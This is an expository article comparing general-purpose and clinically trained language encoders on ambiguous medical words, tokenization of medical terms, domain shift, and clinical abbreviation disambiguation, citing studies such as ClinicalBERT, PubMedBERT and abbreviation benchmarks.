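# General-purpose and clinical language encoders: ambiguous medical terms and the cost of skipping domain adaptation

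## Encoders, clinical notes and domain shift

An encoder is a language model that turns text into vectors, lists of numbers that other software can sort, search or compare. Hospitals and medical researchers use encoders to remove names from records, find diagnoses and drugs in free text, and search notes. The most widely used encoders were trained on books, Wikipedia and web pages, where many words that clinicians write every day are rare or have a different meaning. Researchers have therefore trained some encoders further on medical text.

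Consider an invented line from a surgical ward:

> POD 4 CABG, scant discharge from sternal wound, MS clear. Cont Lasix. Discharge home Fri.

In a clinical note, a patient is on the fourth postoperative day ("POD") after a coronary artery bypass graft ("CABG"), with slight discharge from the wound over the breastbone and a clear mental status ("MS"). Staff are to continue Lasix, a brand of furosemide, which makes the body shed water, and discharge the patient home on Friday. A general reader will probably understand the last instruction but may take "MS" for multiple sclerosis, confuse Lasix with the eye operation LASIK, and not understand "POD" or "CABG". The reader also has to use the neighbouring words to tell that "discharge" first means fluid and then departure.

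### What an encoder takes in and gives out

Most current encoders follow the design that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced at Google in *BERT*. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 entries in BERT. Each token enters the model as a vector that represents its identity and position. A stack of layers, twelve in the smaller version of BERT, then adjusts each vector using all the others in the passage, both before and after it. The model outputs one vector per token, 768 numbers long in that version, plus one for a special marker at the start of the passage, which classifiers use as a summary of the whole passage. Two occurrences of "discharge" in different contexts therefore get different vectors, but whether that difference matches the difference in meaning depends on the training.

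That training needs no human labels. In masked language modelling, a program hides some of the tokens and the model predicts them from the text to the left and right. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of tokens at random. They replaced 80% of those with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and left the remaining 10% as they were, because the mask symbol never appears once the model is in use. If M is the set of chosen positions and x̃ the altered passage, training reduces the quantity

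L = − Σ log p(xᵢ | x̃), summed over the positions i in M,

which is large whenever the model gives a low probability to the token that really stood there. No part of this objective lists the senses of a word. An encoder separates two senses only as far as the training text used them in different surroundings, and BERT's training text was 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia.

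*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ModernBERT, an updated version of BERT. ModernBERT was trained on 2 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific literature, with 30% of tokens masked, and it takes passages of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with BERT's 512. It is still a general encoder, though its training text probably included a fair amount of edited medical prose.

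Developers use a trained encoder in two ways. In fine-tuning, they add a small output layer, train the model on labelled examples of one task, and update all of the weights. Devlin and colleagues could repeat any of their fine-tuning runs within an hour on a single cloud processor. Alternatively, developers leave the encoder frozen and either feed its vectors to a second model or compare them directly, treating nearby vectors as similar in meaning. The choice matters for ambiguous words because labelled examples can teach a fine-tuned model that "discharge" in a wound report means fluid, whereas a frozen encoder keeps only what it learned from its original training text. Devlin and colleagues warned that BERT's whole-passage vector is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning.

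A generative model, such as those behind chatbots, has much the same architecture as an encoder, except that each token can draw only on the tokens before it. This restriction lets the model write one token after another. It also means that the model's vector for the first "discharge" in the ward note reflects "scant" but not "from sternal wound", which comes later. An encoder uses the context on both sides of a token, but it produces vectors and labels rather than prose.

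### How clinicians write

Clinicians write notes for colleagues who can fill in the gaps. *Linguistic and ontological challenges of multiple domains contributing to transformed health ecosystems* gives the example "MCP, pale, cld, 90/45, 130/min". An emergency clinician would read this as a minimally conscious patient with cold skin, low blood pressure and a racing pulse, which together indicate life-threatening shock. Written out in full, the message takes nearly sixty words. A clinician would still understand the short version if "pale" were misspelled and the blood pressure had an extra digit.

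Clinical notes use telegraphic grammar. According to the systematic review *Extracting information from the text of electronic medical records*, consultation notes very rarely contain a grammatical subject and often lack a finite verb, while most text-analysis tools were trained on newspapers and scientific papers. In Finnish intensive-care notes, a heading often serves as the subject, as in this example from *Characteristics of Finnish and Swedish intensive care nursing narratives*: "Diuresis: occasionally profuse".

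Clinical notes contain many abbreviations, mostly undefined. *Processing of Short-Form Content in Clinical Narratives*, a scoping review, attributes them to time pressure and lists three expansions of "MS", which are morphine sulfate, multiple sclerosis and mass spectrometry. The ward note above uses a fourth. Medical training does not always help readers interpret abbreviations, since usage differs by place and specialty. *Deciphering clinical abbreviations with a privacy protecting machine learning system* cites one study that counted as many as 750 abbreviations in 100 discharge summaries, and another in which general practitioners routinely misread six common ones.

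Medical writing spans more than one domain. Research articles cover the same subjects as clinical notes but in a very different style. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) describes biomedical text such as the PubMed collection of abstracts as "fluent, edited, and polished", and contrasts it with notes containing slips like "no evidence of evidence of fracture". This is why encoders with extra training on the research literature are called biomedical, while those with extra training on notes from patient care are called clinical. Bypass surgery will appear many times in a biomedical encoder's training data, usually spelled out or with its abbreviation defined.

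Clinical notes also differ from one another. *Design considerations for a hierarchical semantic compositional framework* reports that primary-care notes are fragmentary, discharge summaries use long narrative sentences, and admission notes may repeat the patient's own lay wording. It describes the sentences in radiology reports as complete and formal, but Lee, Wu and Chiang (2025), in *Clinical ModernBERT*, describe the syntax of these reports as compressed. Headings and templates also add text to notes. According to *Developing a manually annotated clinical document corpus to identify phenotypic information*, clinicians learn to follow set sections to avoid omissions and support billing. But institutions fill in these sections differently. Frings, Rust and colleagues (2025), who examined 436 German discharge summaries from 112 institutions in *Diagnosis decoded*, found that about 52% of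 the diagnosis sections only listed the diagnosis, while 37% added a brief account of its course.

Privacy law keeps most clinical notes inside hospitals. The main exception in English is MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a series of public databases from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its current collection of notes, *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), holds 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports. Researchers must complete a training course and sign a data use agreement for access. De-identification replaced each name or other identifying detail with three underscores, so an encoder that uses these notes is trained on text with blanks in place of patients' names.

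Notes from one hospital therefore have an outsized influence on clinical encoders. Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce that dependence by gathering 20 clinical datasets from several countries to train *BioClinical ModernBERT*. By their own token counts, the two MIMIC collections still supplied more than 97% of the clinical text. MIMIC-IV-Note, the larger of the two, contains no nursing notes or daily progress notes, which are the most telegraphic.

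### Domain shift in two parts

Domain shift is a difference between the text a model was trained on and the text it is used on. Jiang and Zhai (2007), in *Instance Weighting for Domain Adaptation in NLP*, gave a definition that separates two ways for this to happen. Let x be an input, such as a word or a passage, and y its correct label, such as the meaning of the word. The probability of meeting the two together is

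p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x).

Here, p(x) is how often the input x occurs, and p(y | x) is how likely each label y is, given that input. The letter s denotes the source domain, where the model was trained, and t denotes the target domain, where it is used.

A difference in the distribution of inputs between the source and target domains, pₛ(x) ≠ pₜ(x), is called covariate shift (Lemberger and Panico, 2020, *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*). In clinical notes, "CABG", a rare term in general text, becomes routine, misspelled drug names appear, and sentences omit their subjects. Even if every word keeps its meaning, the model can do worse because it best fits the kinds of text that were common in training, which are not the kinds most common in hospital records.

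Lemberger and Panico use the term concept shift for cases where the same input has different label probabilities in the source and target domains, pₛ(y | x) ≠ pₜ(y | x). Jiang and Zhai give the example of a program that finds people's names. In newspapers, "Bush" with a capital is usually a person and "bush" is a plant. Broadcast transcripts have no capitals, so "bush" is often the person and the rule from newspapers gives the wrong answer. Polysemy, where one written form has several meanings, can also cause concept shift. If x is the word "discharge" and y is its sense, the probability of "fluid from a wound" is presumably low across Wikipedia and much higher in surgical notes.

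How much of the domain shift is changed meaning and how much is unfamiliar input depends on what counts as the input. The single word "discharge" changes meaning between general and clinical text, while the phrase "scant discharge from sternal wound" means the same in both but is uncommon outside hospitals. Encoders work on whole passages, so context turns some changed meanings into unfamiliar inputs, which are easier to handle. Context does not settle the remaining cases, either because the note is too short ("MS clear") or because the entire sentence means something else when a clinician writes it.

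In *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023) divide drift between datasets into vocabulary, structure and meaning, and measure each separately. Their example of drift in meaning is "That salamander is sick!", which can be praise or a diagnosis. On product reviews and sentence-pair reasoning, their measures predicted a model's accuracy in a new domain with 16.8% less error on average than earlier measures. They did not test medical text, where the measure of meaning may be the weakest of the three because it compares vectors from RoBERTa, a general encoder. It would miss a shift to a word's clinical sense if RoBERTa does not distinguish that sense from the ordinary one.

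A hospital can detect new words by counting them. Changed meanings are harder to detect because, as Jiang and Zhai observe, unlabelled text from the target domain cannot by itself show where p(y | x) differs. Someone has to label examples or already know which words to check. Further masked language modelling on notes helps somewhat, because it exposes the model to the contexts in which clinicians use each word, but only labelled examples can confirm that the model has learned the right sense.

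People without medical training encounter both kinds of shift. For *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases*, Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues (2022) surveyed 215 adults at the Minnesota State Fair. Respondents marked some phrases as good news, bad news or unsure, and explained others, including "occult infection", in their own words.

| Phrase | Clinical meaning | Answered correctly |
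|---|---|---|
| Cancer screening results are "negative" | No cancer found | 96% |
| Chest X-ray was "unremarkable" | Nothing abnormal | 80% |
| "Your nodes are positive" | The cancer has spread | 67% |
| Neuro exam is "grossly intact" | Normal on the whole | 41% |
| X-ray findings were "quite impressive" | Generally bad news | 21% |
| "NPO at 8 am" | Nothing to eat or drink | 11% |
| "Have you been febrile?" | Have you had a fever? | 9% |
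| "Occult infection" | Hidden infection | 2% |

Readers who do not know "NPO" or "febrile" at least have reason to ask, but "impressive", "grossly" and "occult" are familiar words with a different clinical meaning, so nothing alerts readers to the misunderstanding. More respondents associated an occult infection with a curse than knew it meant a hidden one. The sample was well educated, with 65% holding a bachelor's degree or more, and education made a significant difference for only two of the thirteen phrases. The results show how strongly a word's everyday meaning can displace its clinical one, but the percentages do not predict any encoder's error rate, since even BERT was trained on Wikipedia's medical articles.

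### Encoders in medical pipelines

Encoders usually run in the background, as one step in a longer process. In de-identification, they mark the names and dates that software then removes. In extraction, they label the drugs, findings and procedures in a note, and in coding, they assign the standard codes that hospitals use for billing and statistics. Search systems compare the vector of a question with the vectors of stored documents, often to find passages for a generative model to use. Evaluation tools also compare vectors to score a machine-written summary against a clinician's.

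Laufer, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) built a typical extraction pipeline in *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions*. BioBERT, a biomedical encoder, finds the planned tests and the time phrases in a note, a second component links each test to its time, and fixed rules turn phrases such as "in two weeks" into dates. The pipeline reached an F1 of 0.997 for complete pairs of test and date, and 0.986 on types of test absent from its training. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported items that are right) and recall (the share of true items that the system finds). A fine-tuned LLaMA-3 model with 8 billion parameters named the tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.51 to 0.57 on the pairs. The notes were synthetic, and both generative models in the comparison, LLaMA-3 and GPT-4o-mini, were small and dated by 2026. Even so, the pipeline has a practical advantage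 because staff can see whether the link or the rule caused a wrong date.

Encoders remain in use alongside large generative models mainly because they are cheaper to run. ModernBERT comes in versions with 149 million and 395 million parameters. Warner and colleagues designed it for ordinary graphics processors, so a hospital can run it over millions of notes without sending them to an outside company. When they wrote their paper, encoders for search made up more than half of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public library of models.

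Encoders are no longer always more accurate than generative models. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, November 2026) compared two BERT models with nine openly available generative models at finding and labelling 113 categories of clinical expression in Japanese case reports. After fine-tuning on 1,672 sentences, the BERT models had F1 scores of 0.836 and 0.841 under a rule that accepts partial matches. The best generative model without fine-tuning scored 0.337, though the test did not include the strongest commercial models. With fine-tuning and a high enough limit on output length, all eight generative models with at least 13 billion parameters beat the encoders, scoring 0.882 to 0.914. But these models are more than a hundred times the size of the original BERT, and the longest runs needed two to four 48-gigabyte graphics processors.

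More surprisingly, the encoder trained on Japanese Wikipedia scored higher than the one trained on Japanese clinical records, at 0.841 against 0.836. When the wording had to match exactly, its lead grew to 0.803 against 0.764. The two models also tokenize text differently, so the gap cannot be attributed to training text alone.

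## How a general encoder splits and interprets an ambiguous medical word

To read "discharge" in the ward note, an encoder looks the word up in its vocabulary, fetches a starting vector, and adjusts that vector based on the nearby words. Rare medical terms are a problem at the lookup step because the vocabulary has no entry for them. "Discharge" is common enough to have an entry, but that one entry covers all its senses.

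### Vocabulary lookup and splitting

Developers build the vocabulary before they train the model. *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Gu, Tinn and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual procedure. A program starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of pieces into a new entry until the vocabulary reaches a set size. BERT uses a variant, WordPiece, that chooses pieces by how well they fit a simple probability model of the text. Both methods keep frequent words whole and leave rare words in pieces.

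Which words are frequent depends on the text. BERT's vocabulary comes from Wikipedia and books. Gu and colleagues trained a biomedical encoder, PubMedBERT, entirely on PubMed abstracts and took its vocabulary from the same abstracts. SciBERT, an earlier model, has a vocabulary from biomedical and computer science papers. The three vocabularies treat common medical terms as follows:

| Term | BERT | SciBERT | PubMedBERT |
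|---|---|---|---|
| insulin | insulin | insulin | insulin |
| hypertension | hyper-tension | hypertension | hypertension |
| lymphoma | l-ym-ph-oma | lymphoma | lymphoma |
| lidocaine | lid-oca-ine | lidocaine | lidocaine |
| naloxone | na-lo-xon-e | nal-oxo-ne | naloxone |

BERT's split of "hypertension" happens to follow the word's meaning, but its split of "lymphoma" produces meaningless pieces. Some splits introduce an ambiguity that the word lacked. The first piece of "lidocaine", a local anaesthetic, is the same token as the everyday word "lid". According to *Pre-training technique to localize medical BERT and enhance biomedical BERT* (2020), BERT splits "appendicitis" into app-end-ici-tis, so the first piece is the token for "app".

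Splitting words also makes passages longer. In a set of sentences about drug interactions, Gu and colleagues counted an average of 106 tokens with BERT's vocabulary and 76 with PubMedBERT's. In a set of biomedical questions with reference texts, the averages were 702 and 541. Both exceed BERT's limit of 512 tokens, so the software cuts off the end of many passages, and it cuts more with the general vocabulary.

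### From one starting vector to a vector in context

The encoder next gives each token a starting vector, which is the sum of three parts:

h⁰ᵢ = E(tokenᵢ) + P(i) + S(i)

E is the vector stored for that vocabulary entry, P marks the token's position i, and S marks which of two input texts it belongs to in tasks that compare texts. Nothing in the sum depends on meaning, so "discharge" from a wound and "discharge" home start out identical apart from position. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) build on this fact in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, using the example of "current", which can be electrical, financial or oceanic. All three uses share one starting vector, so any difference between them in later layers must come from the context.

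The layers then mix in the context. In simplified form, each layer computes

hᵢ(new) = Σ aᵢⱼ · f(hⱼ), summed over all tokens j,

where f is a transformation learned in training and the attention weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1. The weight aᵢⱼ is large when token i's current vector matches token j's in a way that training made useful. In "scant discharge from sternal wound", a well-trained encoder would give "wound" a large weight when it updates "discharge", which moves the vector towards the fluid sense. By the next layer, the vector for "wound" already reflects "sternal", so the evidence accumulates. The same mechanism lets the model combine the four pieces of "naloxone" into something that represents the drug.

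Marques and colleagues measure the resulting separation with the silhouette coefficient. For one occurrence of a word, let a be its average distance to other occurrences from the same subject area, and b its average distance to occurrences from the other area. Then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

which is near 0 when the two groups overlap and approaches 1 as they separate. The average should be close to 0 for the starting vectors, and its rise through the layers shows how much the context contributes.

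*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) tracked ambiguous words through three generative models and found that the distance between a word's two uses peaked in the middle layers, then partly shrank. Encoders may behave differently, since earlier work that Marques and colleagues survey found encoders' later layers more informative. Still, developers who take vectors from a frozen model usually use the last layer, and they should check that it separates senses best.

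### What splitting costs

A medical vocabulary splits fewer medical words, so testing its benefit helps show how much splitting hurts an encoder. Gu and colleagues compared two encoders trained on PubMed abstracts. One continued from BERT and kept its vocabulary, and the other, PubMedBERT, started afresh with a PubMed vocabulary. Across 13 biomedical test sets, the first averaged 79.96 and PubMedBERT averaged 81.16, but about three quarters of that difference comes from one set of yes/no questions with only 140 test items. Gu and colleagues also gave the PubMed vocabulary to an encoder trained first on general text and then on PubMed. It averaged 80.03, slightly below the 80.34 of BioBERT, which uses BERT's vocabulary. The vocabulary alone therefore seems to explain little of PubMedBERT's advantage.

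Jiménez Gutiérrez, Sun and Su (2023) reached a similar result in *Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization*. Medical terms are largely built from Greek and Latin parts, such as "nephr-" for kidney and "-ectomy" for surgical removal. BERT's tokenizer had an F1 of 16.2 out of 100 when compared with human judgements of where these parts begin and end, and PubMedBERT's had 19.2. The researchers built a tokenizer that scored 48.5, then trained two encoders in the same way on the same text, one with the new tokenizer and one with PubMedBERT's. The encoders performed almost identically. On one standard test of finding disease names, for instance, the encoder with the new tokenizer had an F1 of 86.7 and the other had 87.1.

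A small case study in the same paper suggests why. PubMedBERT's tokenizer splits "neuromodulation" into "neuromod" and "ulation". When Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues averaged the starting vectors of these pieces, the nearest words included "immunomodulation" and "immunoregulation", which also end in the piece "ulation" but concern the immune system. In the model's output, "neuroexcitation" and "neuroregulation" replaced them, so the layers had corrected the error that the split introduced. However, both encoders had trained on about 4 billion words of medical text, where such pieces often occur together. A general encoder has had fewer chances to learn the meaning of a split word such as "naloxone" ("na-lo-xon-e").

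Splitting jargon may therefore still cause errors in clinical notes. For *CLIP* (2021), Mullenbach, Pruksachatkun and colleagues had physicians mark the sentences in 718 MIMIC discharge notes that called for follow-up, such as a test or an appointment. They trained several BERT models to find these sentences and examined one model's errors. It missed some plain instructions that contained split terms, including "follow up with pcp" (primary care physician) and "plan for repeat chest xray". Another sentence asked for "chest pt as pt is at risk for aspiration", where "pt" means first physiotherapy and then patient. BERT's vocabulary splits "pt" into two letters, and the model wrongly labelled the sentence as an appointment.

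Mullenbach and colleagues say only that splitting may have interfered. They do not report how often the model correctly handled sentences with split terms, so the examples cannot show that splitting raised the error rate. The model made these errors even after further training on about a million sentences from MIMIC notes, though it still used BERT's vocabulary.

A count in the same paper weakens the case against splitting. In samples of 100 sentences, the discharge notes had 2.10 split words per sentence, CNN news had 0.91, and a collection based on Wikipedia topics had 2.15. General text can evidently contain as many split words as clinical notes. It probably matters more whether the same pieces appeared together in the encoder's training data.

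### Sense frequency

Words such as "discharge" pose a different problem, because the encoder has met them often, but mostly in another sense. An invented example shows how this can outweigh the context. Suppose that in general text "discharge" means fluid from a wound once for every 19 times it means something else. Suppose also that the surrounding words are ten times as likely to appear with the wound sense as with the others. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence:

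odds = (1/19) × 10 = 10/19, so probability = 10/29 ≈ 0.34.

If the prior odds of the clinical sense are 1 to 19, the other senses remain more likely even when the context favours the clinical sense by 10 to 1. In surgical notes where the clinical sense accounts for half of all uses, the prior odds are even, and the same context raises the probability of the clinical sense to 10/11, or about 0.91. To reach that probability from odds of 1 to 19, the context would have to favour the clinical sense by 190 to 1.

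An encoder's training loss is a sum over all hidden tokens, so if 19 of every 20 uses of a word have an everyday sense, those uses have most of the influence on how the encoder represents the word, even though it does not literally do the calculation in the example or store any odds. Context may also be weaker evidence than in the example, because "sternal" points clearly to a wound only if the encoder has learned what "sternal" means.

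Tests on ordinary English words show that a model can identify a word's common sense far more reliably than its rare one. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) examined "may" and "must", which can express permission or obligation ("you may go") or a judgement of likelihood ("it may rain"). GPT-2, a small generative model from 2019, scored 99% on "may" in its more frequent sense, likelihood, and 26% on permission. For "must", it scored 99% on obligation and 8% on likelihood. RoBERTa, a general encoder, did about equally well on both senses and better overall. One possible reason is that the words after "may" often settle its meaning, and only an encoder can use them. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-2 scored at least 95% on all four senses. The model therefore contains information about the rare senses, and the result depends on how a test extracts it.

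A clear context can also overcome a strong default. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025) scored how far a passage shifts a language model's answer towards a given sense. For "doctor", passages that supported the academic sense scored 1.000, close to a complete shift. Passages that supported the medical sense scored 0.002, presumably because the model's default answer was already a physician.

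More context helped in the discharge notes too. When Mullenbach and colleagues gave general BERT the two sentences on either side of the one it had to label, its F1 rose from 0.758 to 0.791. An encoder trained on discharge summaries reached only 0.767 without the extra sentences. Some of the gain from context is unrelated to word meaning, since neighbouring sentences often have the same label. But a pipeline that feeds an encoder isolated sentences or phrases still discards evidence the encoder could use.

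The largest generative models have mostly overcome this problem in general English. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), the leading models chose the right dictionary sense 93.4% to 95.2% of the time, even when the options were listed in random order rather than most frequent first. These models are far larger than encoders, and the test did not cover clinical text.

### The nearest neighbours of "discharge"

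The best-known evidence that clinical training changes an encoder's reading of "discharge" comes from Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019). In *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, they introduced ClinicalBERT, a group of encoders trained further on about 2 million MIMIC notes. They took nine words, three each for diseases, hospital operations and everyday things, and listed the three words with the nearest vectors in BioBERT and in ClinicalBERT. Four of the nine show the range:

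| Word | Nearest in BioBERT | Nearest in ClinicalBERT |
|---|---|---|
| discharge | admission, wave, sight | words from hospital operations |
| glucose | insulin, exhaustion, dioxide | potassium, sodium, sugar |
| pneumonia | vaccine, infection, plague | consolidation, tuberculosis, infection |
| newspaper | news, official, industry | publication, organization, publicity |

The ClinicalBERT neighbours are closer to what a clinician would expect. Notes often report glucose alongside potassium and sodium, as results from the same blood sample. Radiologists use "consolidation" to mean lung tissue that has filled with fluid. For everyday words such as "newspaper", the two models hardly differ.

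This evidence is suggestive but limited. Alsentzer and colleagues judged only nine words, by eye and without a score. They compared ClinicalBERT with BioBERT, which had already been trained on medical research, so the table does not show how general BERT represents "discharge". Nearest neighbours can also reflect spelling more than meaning. *Leveraging medical context to recommend semantically similar terms for chart reviews* reports that the closest terms to the drug name Keppra in BioBERT are mostly misspellings of it.

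The table also shows little about ambiguity, because it gives one list for each word, whereas an encoder produces a different vector for each use. ClinicalBERT's neighbours for "discharge" all concern running a hospital, not wounds. Training on notes may have only replaced one dominant sense with another, which would help with "discharge home Fri" but not with "scant discharge from sternal wound".

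### Medical terms that general BERT handles well

In *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Disease Knowledge*, Alghanmi, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert (2021) found that general BERT did better on medical terminology than the evidence above suggests. They asked encoders to decide whether a sentence about a patient implied a given disease. In the terminology category, the sentence named the disease in other words, such as "high blood pressure" for hypertension or "urinary tract infection" for UTI. For each of the 259 true pairs, the researchers made false ones by substituting up to ten similar diseases. They also kept each test disease out of the training examples, so that a correct answer had to come from what the encoder already knew.

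General BERT averaged an F1 of 72, compared with 74 for ClinicalBERT, 75 for SciBERT and 76 for BioBERT. BERT's score varied by about 3 points between runs. On hypertension and related terms, BERT and ClinicalBERT both scored 84, even though their shared vocabulary splits the word "hypertension". All four models scored 0 on GERD, a form of acid reflux.

Inferring a disease from other facts was much harder for every model. General BERT scored highest of the four when the sentence gave symptoms, at 51 compared with 47 to 49 for the others. Alghanmi and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia describes symptoms more than research papers do. When the sentence gave treatments, BERT scored lowest, at 45 compared with 51 to 54 for the others.

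When Alghanmi and colleagues used random diseases instead of similar ones in the false pairs, all the models improved, but general BERT fell clearly behind the others in most categories. Medical training apparently helped the encoders recognise that two terms belong to different areas of medicine, but helped less with distinguishing closely related diseases. The neighbour lists for "glucose" and "pneumonia" are consistent with this, since they also show related terms moving closer together.

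The kind of medical text used in training also matters. In *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024) hid the name of a gene or chemical in sentences from recent PubMed abstracts and had 16 models rank the candidates. The three models trained only on biomedical text performed best. Models trained first on general text and then on medical text, including ClinicalBERT, did not clearly differ from the general ones. ClinicalBERT was also worse than general BERT at predicting the wording of these sentences. Its pseudo-perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts each token from the rest, was 19.0 on the gene sentences, compared with 14.4 for BERT. ClinicalBERT was adapted to intensive-care notes, and PubMed abstracts are unfamiliar text for it, so these results are weak evidence of how well it performs on notes.

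These results show that BERT can match many disease names to their paraphrases, whether or not it has to split the names. This counts against the simple explanation that general encoders fail because medical words are unfamiliar to them. The results do not test the sense-frequency problem, because "hypertension" and "urinary tract infection" have no competing everyday sense. Clinical training seems to matter more when one form has several meanings. *Automatically disambiguating medical acronyms with ontology-aware deep learning* reports that ClinicalBERT expanded medical acronyms significantly better than the original BERT.

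A direct test would run several hundred uses of "discharge" from real notes, each labelled as fluid or departure, through a frozen general encoder and a frozen clinical one, then compare the silhouette coefficients layer by layer. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The toolkit from Marques and colleagues comes close, but it uses a Wikipedia article's subject as a stand-in for a word's sense. This fails in hospital records, where both senses of "discharge" can occur in the same note, so clinicians would have to label each use by hand.

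## Abbreviations, anatomical terms and drug names

Researchers have labelled far more uses of abbreviations than of words like "discharge", so the clearest measurements of how an encoder distinguishes between senses come from abbreviations. There are hardly any such measurements for anatomical terms. There are several for drug names, but most of them are of generative models, not encoders.

### Abbreviations

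Different medical terms can share the same abbreviation. *Word sense disambiguation of acronyms in clinical narratives* (Chopard, Corcoran and Spasić, 2024) gives the example of "ED", which can mean emergency department, eating disorder, emotional disorder, elbow disarticulation (amputation through the elbow) or erectile dysfunction. It also cites a finding that almost a third of clinical abbreviations are ambiguous. A search for "ED" returns notes about unrelated conditions, and a search for "thrombosis" misses notes that mention only "DVT" (deep vein thrombosis). According to figures in *Deciphering Abbreviations in Malaysian Clinical Notes Using Machine Learning* (Mohd Sulaiman, Bulgiba and colleagues, 2025), 9% to 12% of physicians in Malaysia had made wrong diagnoses and given wrong treatments because they misread abbreviations.

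Abbreviations have fewer meanings within a single collection of notes than in a dictionary. For *Automatically disambiguating medical acronyms with ontology-aware deep learning*, medical students labelled up to 50 sentences for each of 270 abbreviations in a set of discharge summaries. Only 24 of the 270 had more than one meaning there. The other meanings presumably occur in other specialties and hospitals, so a model is most likely to misread an abbreviation when it is moved from one hospital to another.

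In the usual form of the task, a program receives a sentence, an abbreviation and a list of possible expansions, and has to pick the right expansion. Sung, Hu and Chen (2024), in *Disambiguating Clinical Abbreviations by One-to-All Classification*, use the example of a patient who has had a "BK amputation". "BK" can mean "below knee" or the BK virus. The encoder reads the sentence once with each candidate attached, and an output layer estimates the probability that the candidate is correct. For a sentence s with candidates e₁ to eₙ, the program chooses

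ê = the eᵢ with the highest p(correct | s, eᵢ).

During training, the correct pair is labeled 1 and every other pair 0. Because the candidate is part of the input, one model can handle all abbreviations, which is why Sung and colleagues call the method "one-to-all". The alternative is a separate classifier for each abbreviation, but one public database lists more than 80,000 medical abbreviations. Neither method can choose an expansion that is missing from the list. Chopard and colleagues report that the two largest biomedical lists covered only 74.8% and 68.0% of the acronyms in clinical notes.

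Labelled examples are scarce, so researchers often generate them by reverse substitution. A program finds a sentence that contains "intravenous fluid", replaces the phrase with "ivf", and keeps the original phrase as the label. But clinicians spell out some terms much more often than others. According to *Automatically disambiguating medical acronyms with ontology-aware deep learning*, the MIMIC-III notes contain "intravenous fluids" 2,503 times and "in vitro fertilization" not once. In a test set from the University of Minnesota, fertilization is the more common meaning of "IVF", with 294 uses to 181. Reverse substitution on the MIMIC-III notes would produce no training examples of that sense. The researchers filled such gaps with sentences about related concepts, such as "assisted fertilization".

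ClinicalBERT significantly outperformed the original BERT in this study, but the size of its advantage is unclear because the main results include no score for BERT. ClinicalBERT did worse than a much simpler neural network that used fixed word vectors and a window of three words. Averaged over 65 abbreviations in the Minnesota set, ClinicalBERT was right 64.8% of the time and the simple network 67.2%. Adding the sentences about related concepts to the training examples raised these scores to 72.1% and 81.3%, and both gains were larger than the original gap between the models.

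Sung and colleagues directly compared BERT, ClinicalBERT and BlueBERT, another medically trained encoder, by fine-tuning and testing each on labelled data.

| Encoder | Accuracy on research abstracts | Accuracy on Minnesota clinical notes |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.6% | 97.6% |
| ClinicalBERT | 94.8% | 98.3% |
| BlueBERT | 95.4% | 98.4% |

On the clinical notes, ClinicalBERT made about 28% fewer errors than BERT, but BERT made so few that the gain was only 0.7 percentage points. ClinicalBERT's 98.3% here is far above its 64.8% in the earlier study, even though both test sets come from the same university. The most likely reason is that Sung and colleagues trained on labelled sentences from the same collection as the test, whereas the earlier study trained on machine-generated examples from Boston.

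That advantage can disappear when the notes come from somewhere else. Sung and colleagues ran BlueBERT, fine-tuned on the Minnesota notes, on 998 sentences from the neurology department of a Taiwanese hospital. They tested five abbreviations and made sure the candidate lists included the correct expansions. Accuracy was above 96% for "ER" and "CVA" but 77% for "PM", 62% for "DM" and 0% for "PA". After they added five Taiwanese documents to the training data, accuracy rose to 100% for "PM" and "PA" and 70% for "DM". With ten documents, "DM" also reached 100%. Some of these figures may be based on only a few sentences, but the changes are far larger than any difference between encoders in the table.

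Mohd Sulaiman and colleagues trained word vectors on 29,895 Malaysian discharge summaries, about 7 million words, and compared them with FastText vectors trained on 16 billion words from Wikipedia and the web. Word vectors of this kind are older and simpler than encoders, and they give each word one fixed vector whatever its context. To include context, the researchers averaged the vectors of the abbreviation and the words around it, then gave the result to a classifier.

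| Abbreviation | Senses in the notes | F1, general vectors | F1, local vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBG | capillary blood glucose, capillary blood gas | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| MG | milligram, magnesium | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| MR | modified release, mitral regurgitation, mister | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| PR | pulse rate, per rectal, pulmonary regurgitation | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| T | tablet, temperature, time, to | 0.78 | 0.93 |

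The general vectors did little or no better than simple features such as word position, which scored 0.87 on "MR" and 0.79 on "T". But the comparison between general and local vectors favours the local ones, because their training text included the notes used for testing, though without the labels. On the related task of deciding whether a word is an abbreviation, the general vectors scored higher with a support vector machine (0.92 to 0.84), while the local vectors scored higher with a decision tree (0.95 to 0.92). The study shows that a small amount of local text can be more useful than a large amount of general text, but a general encoder might have done better than FastText.

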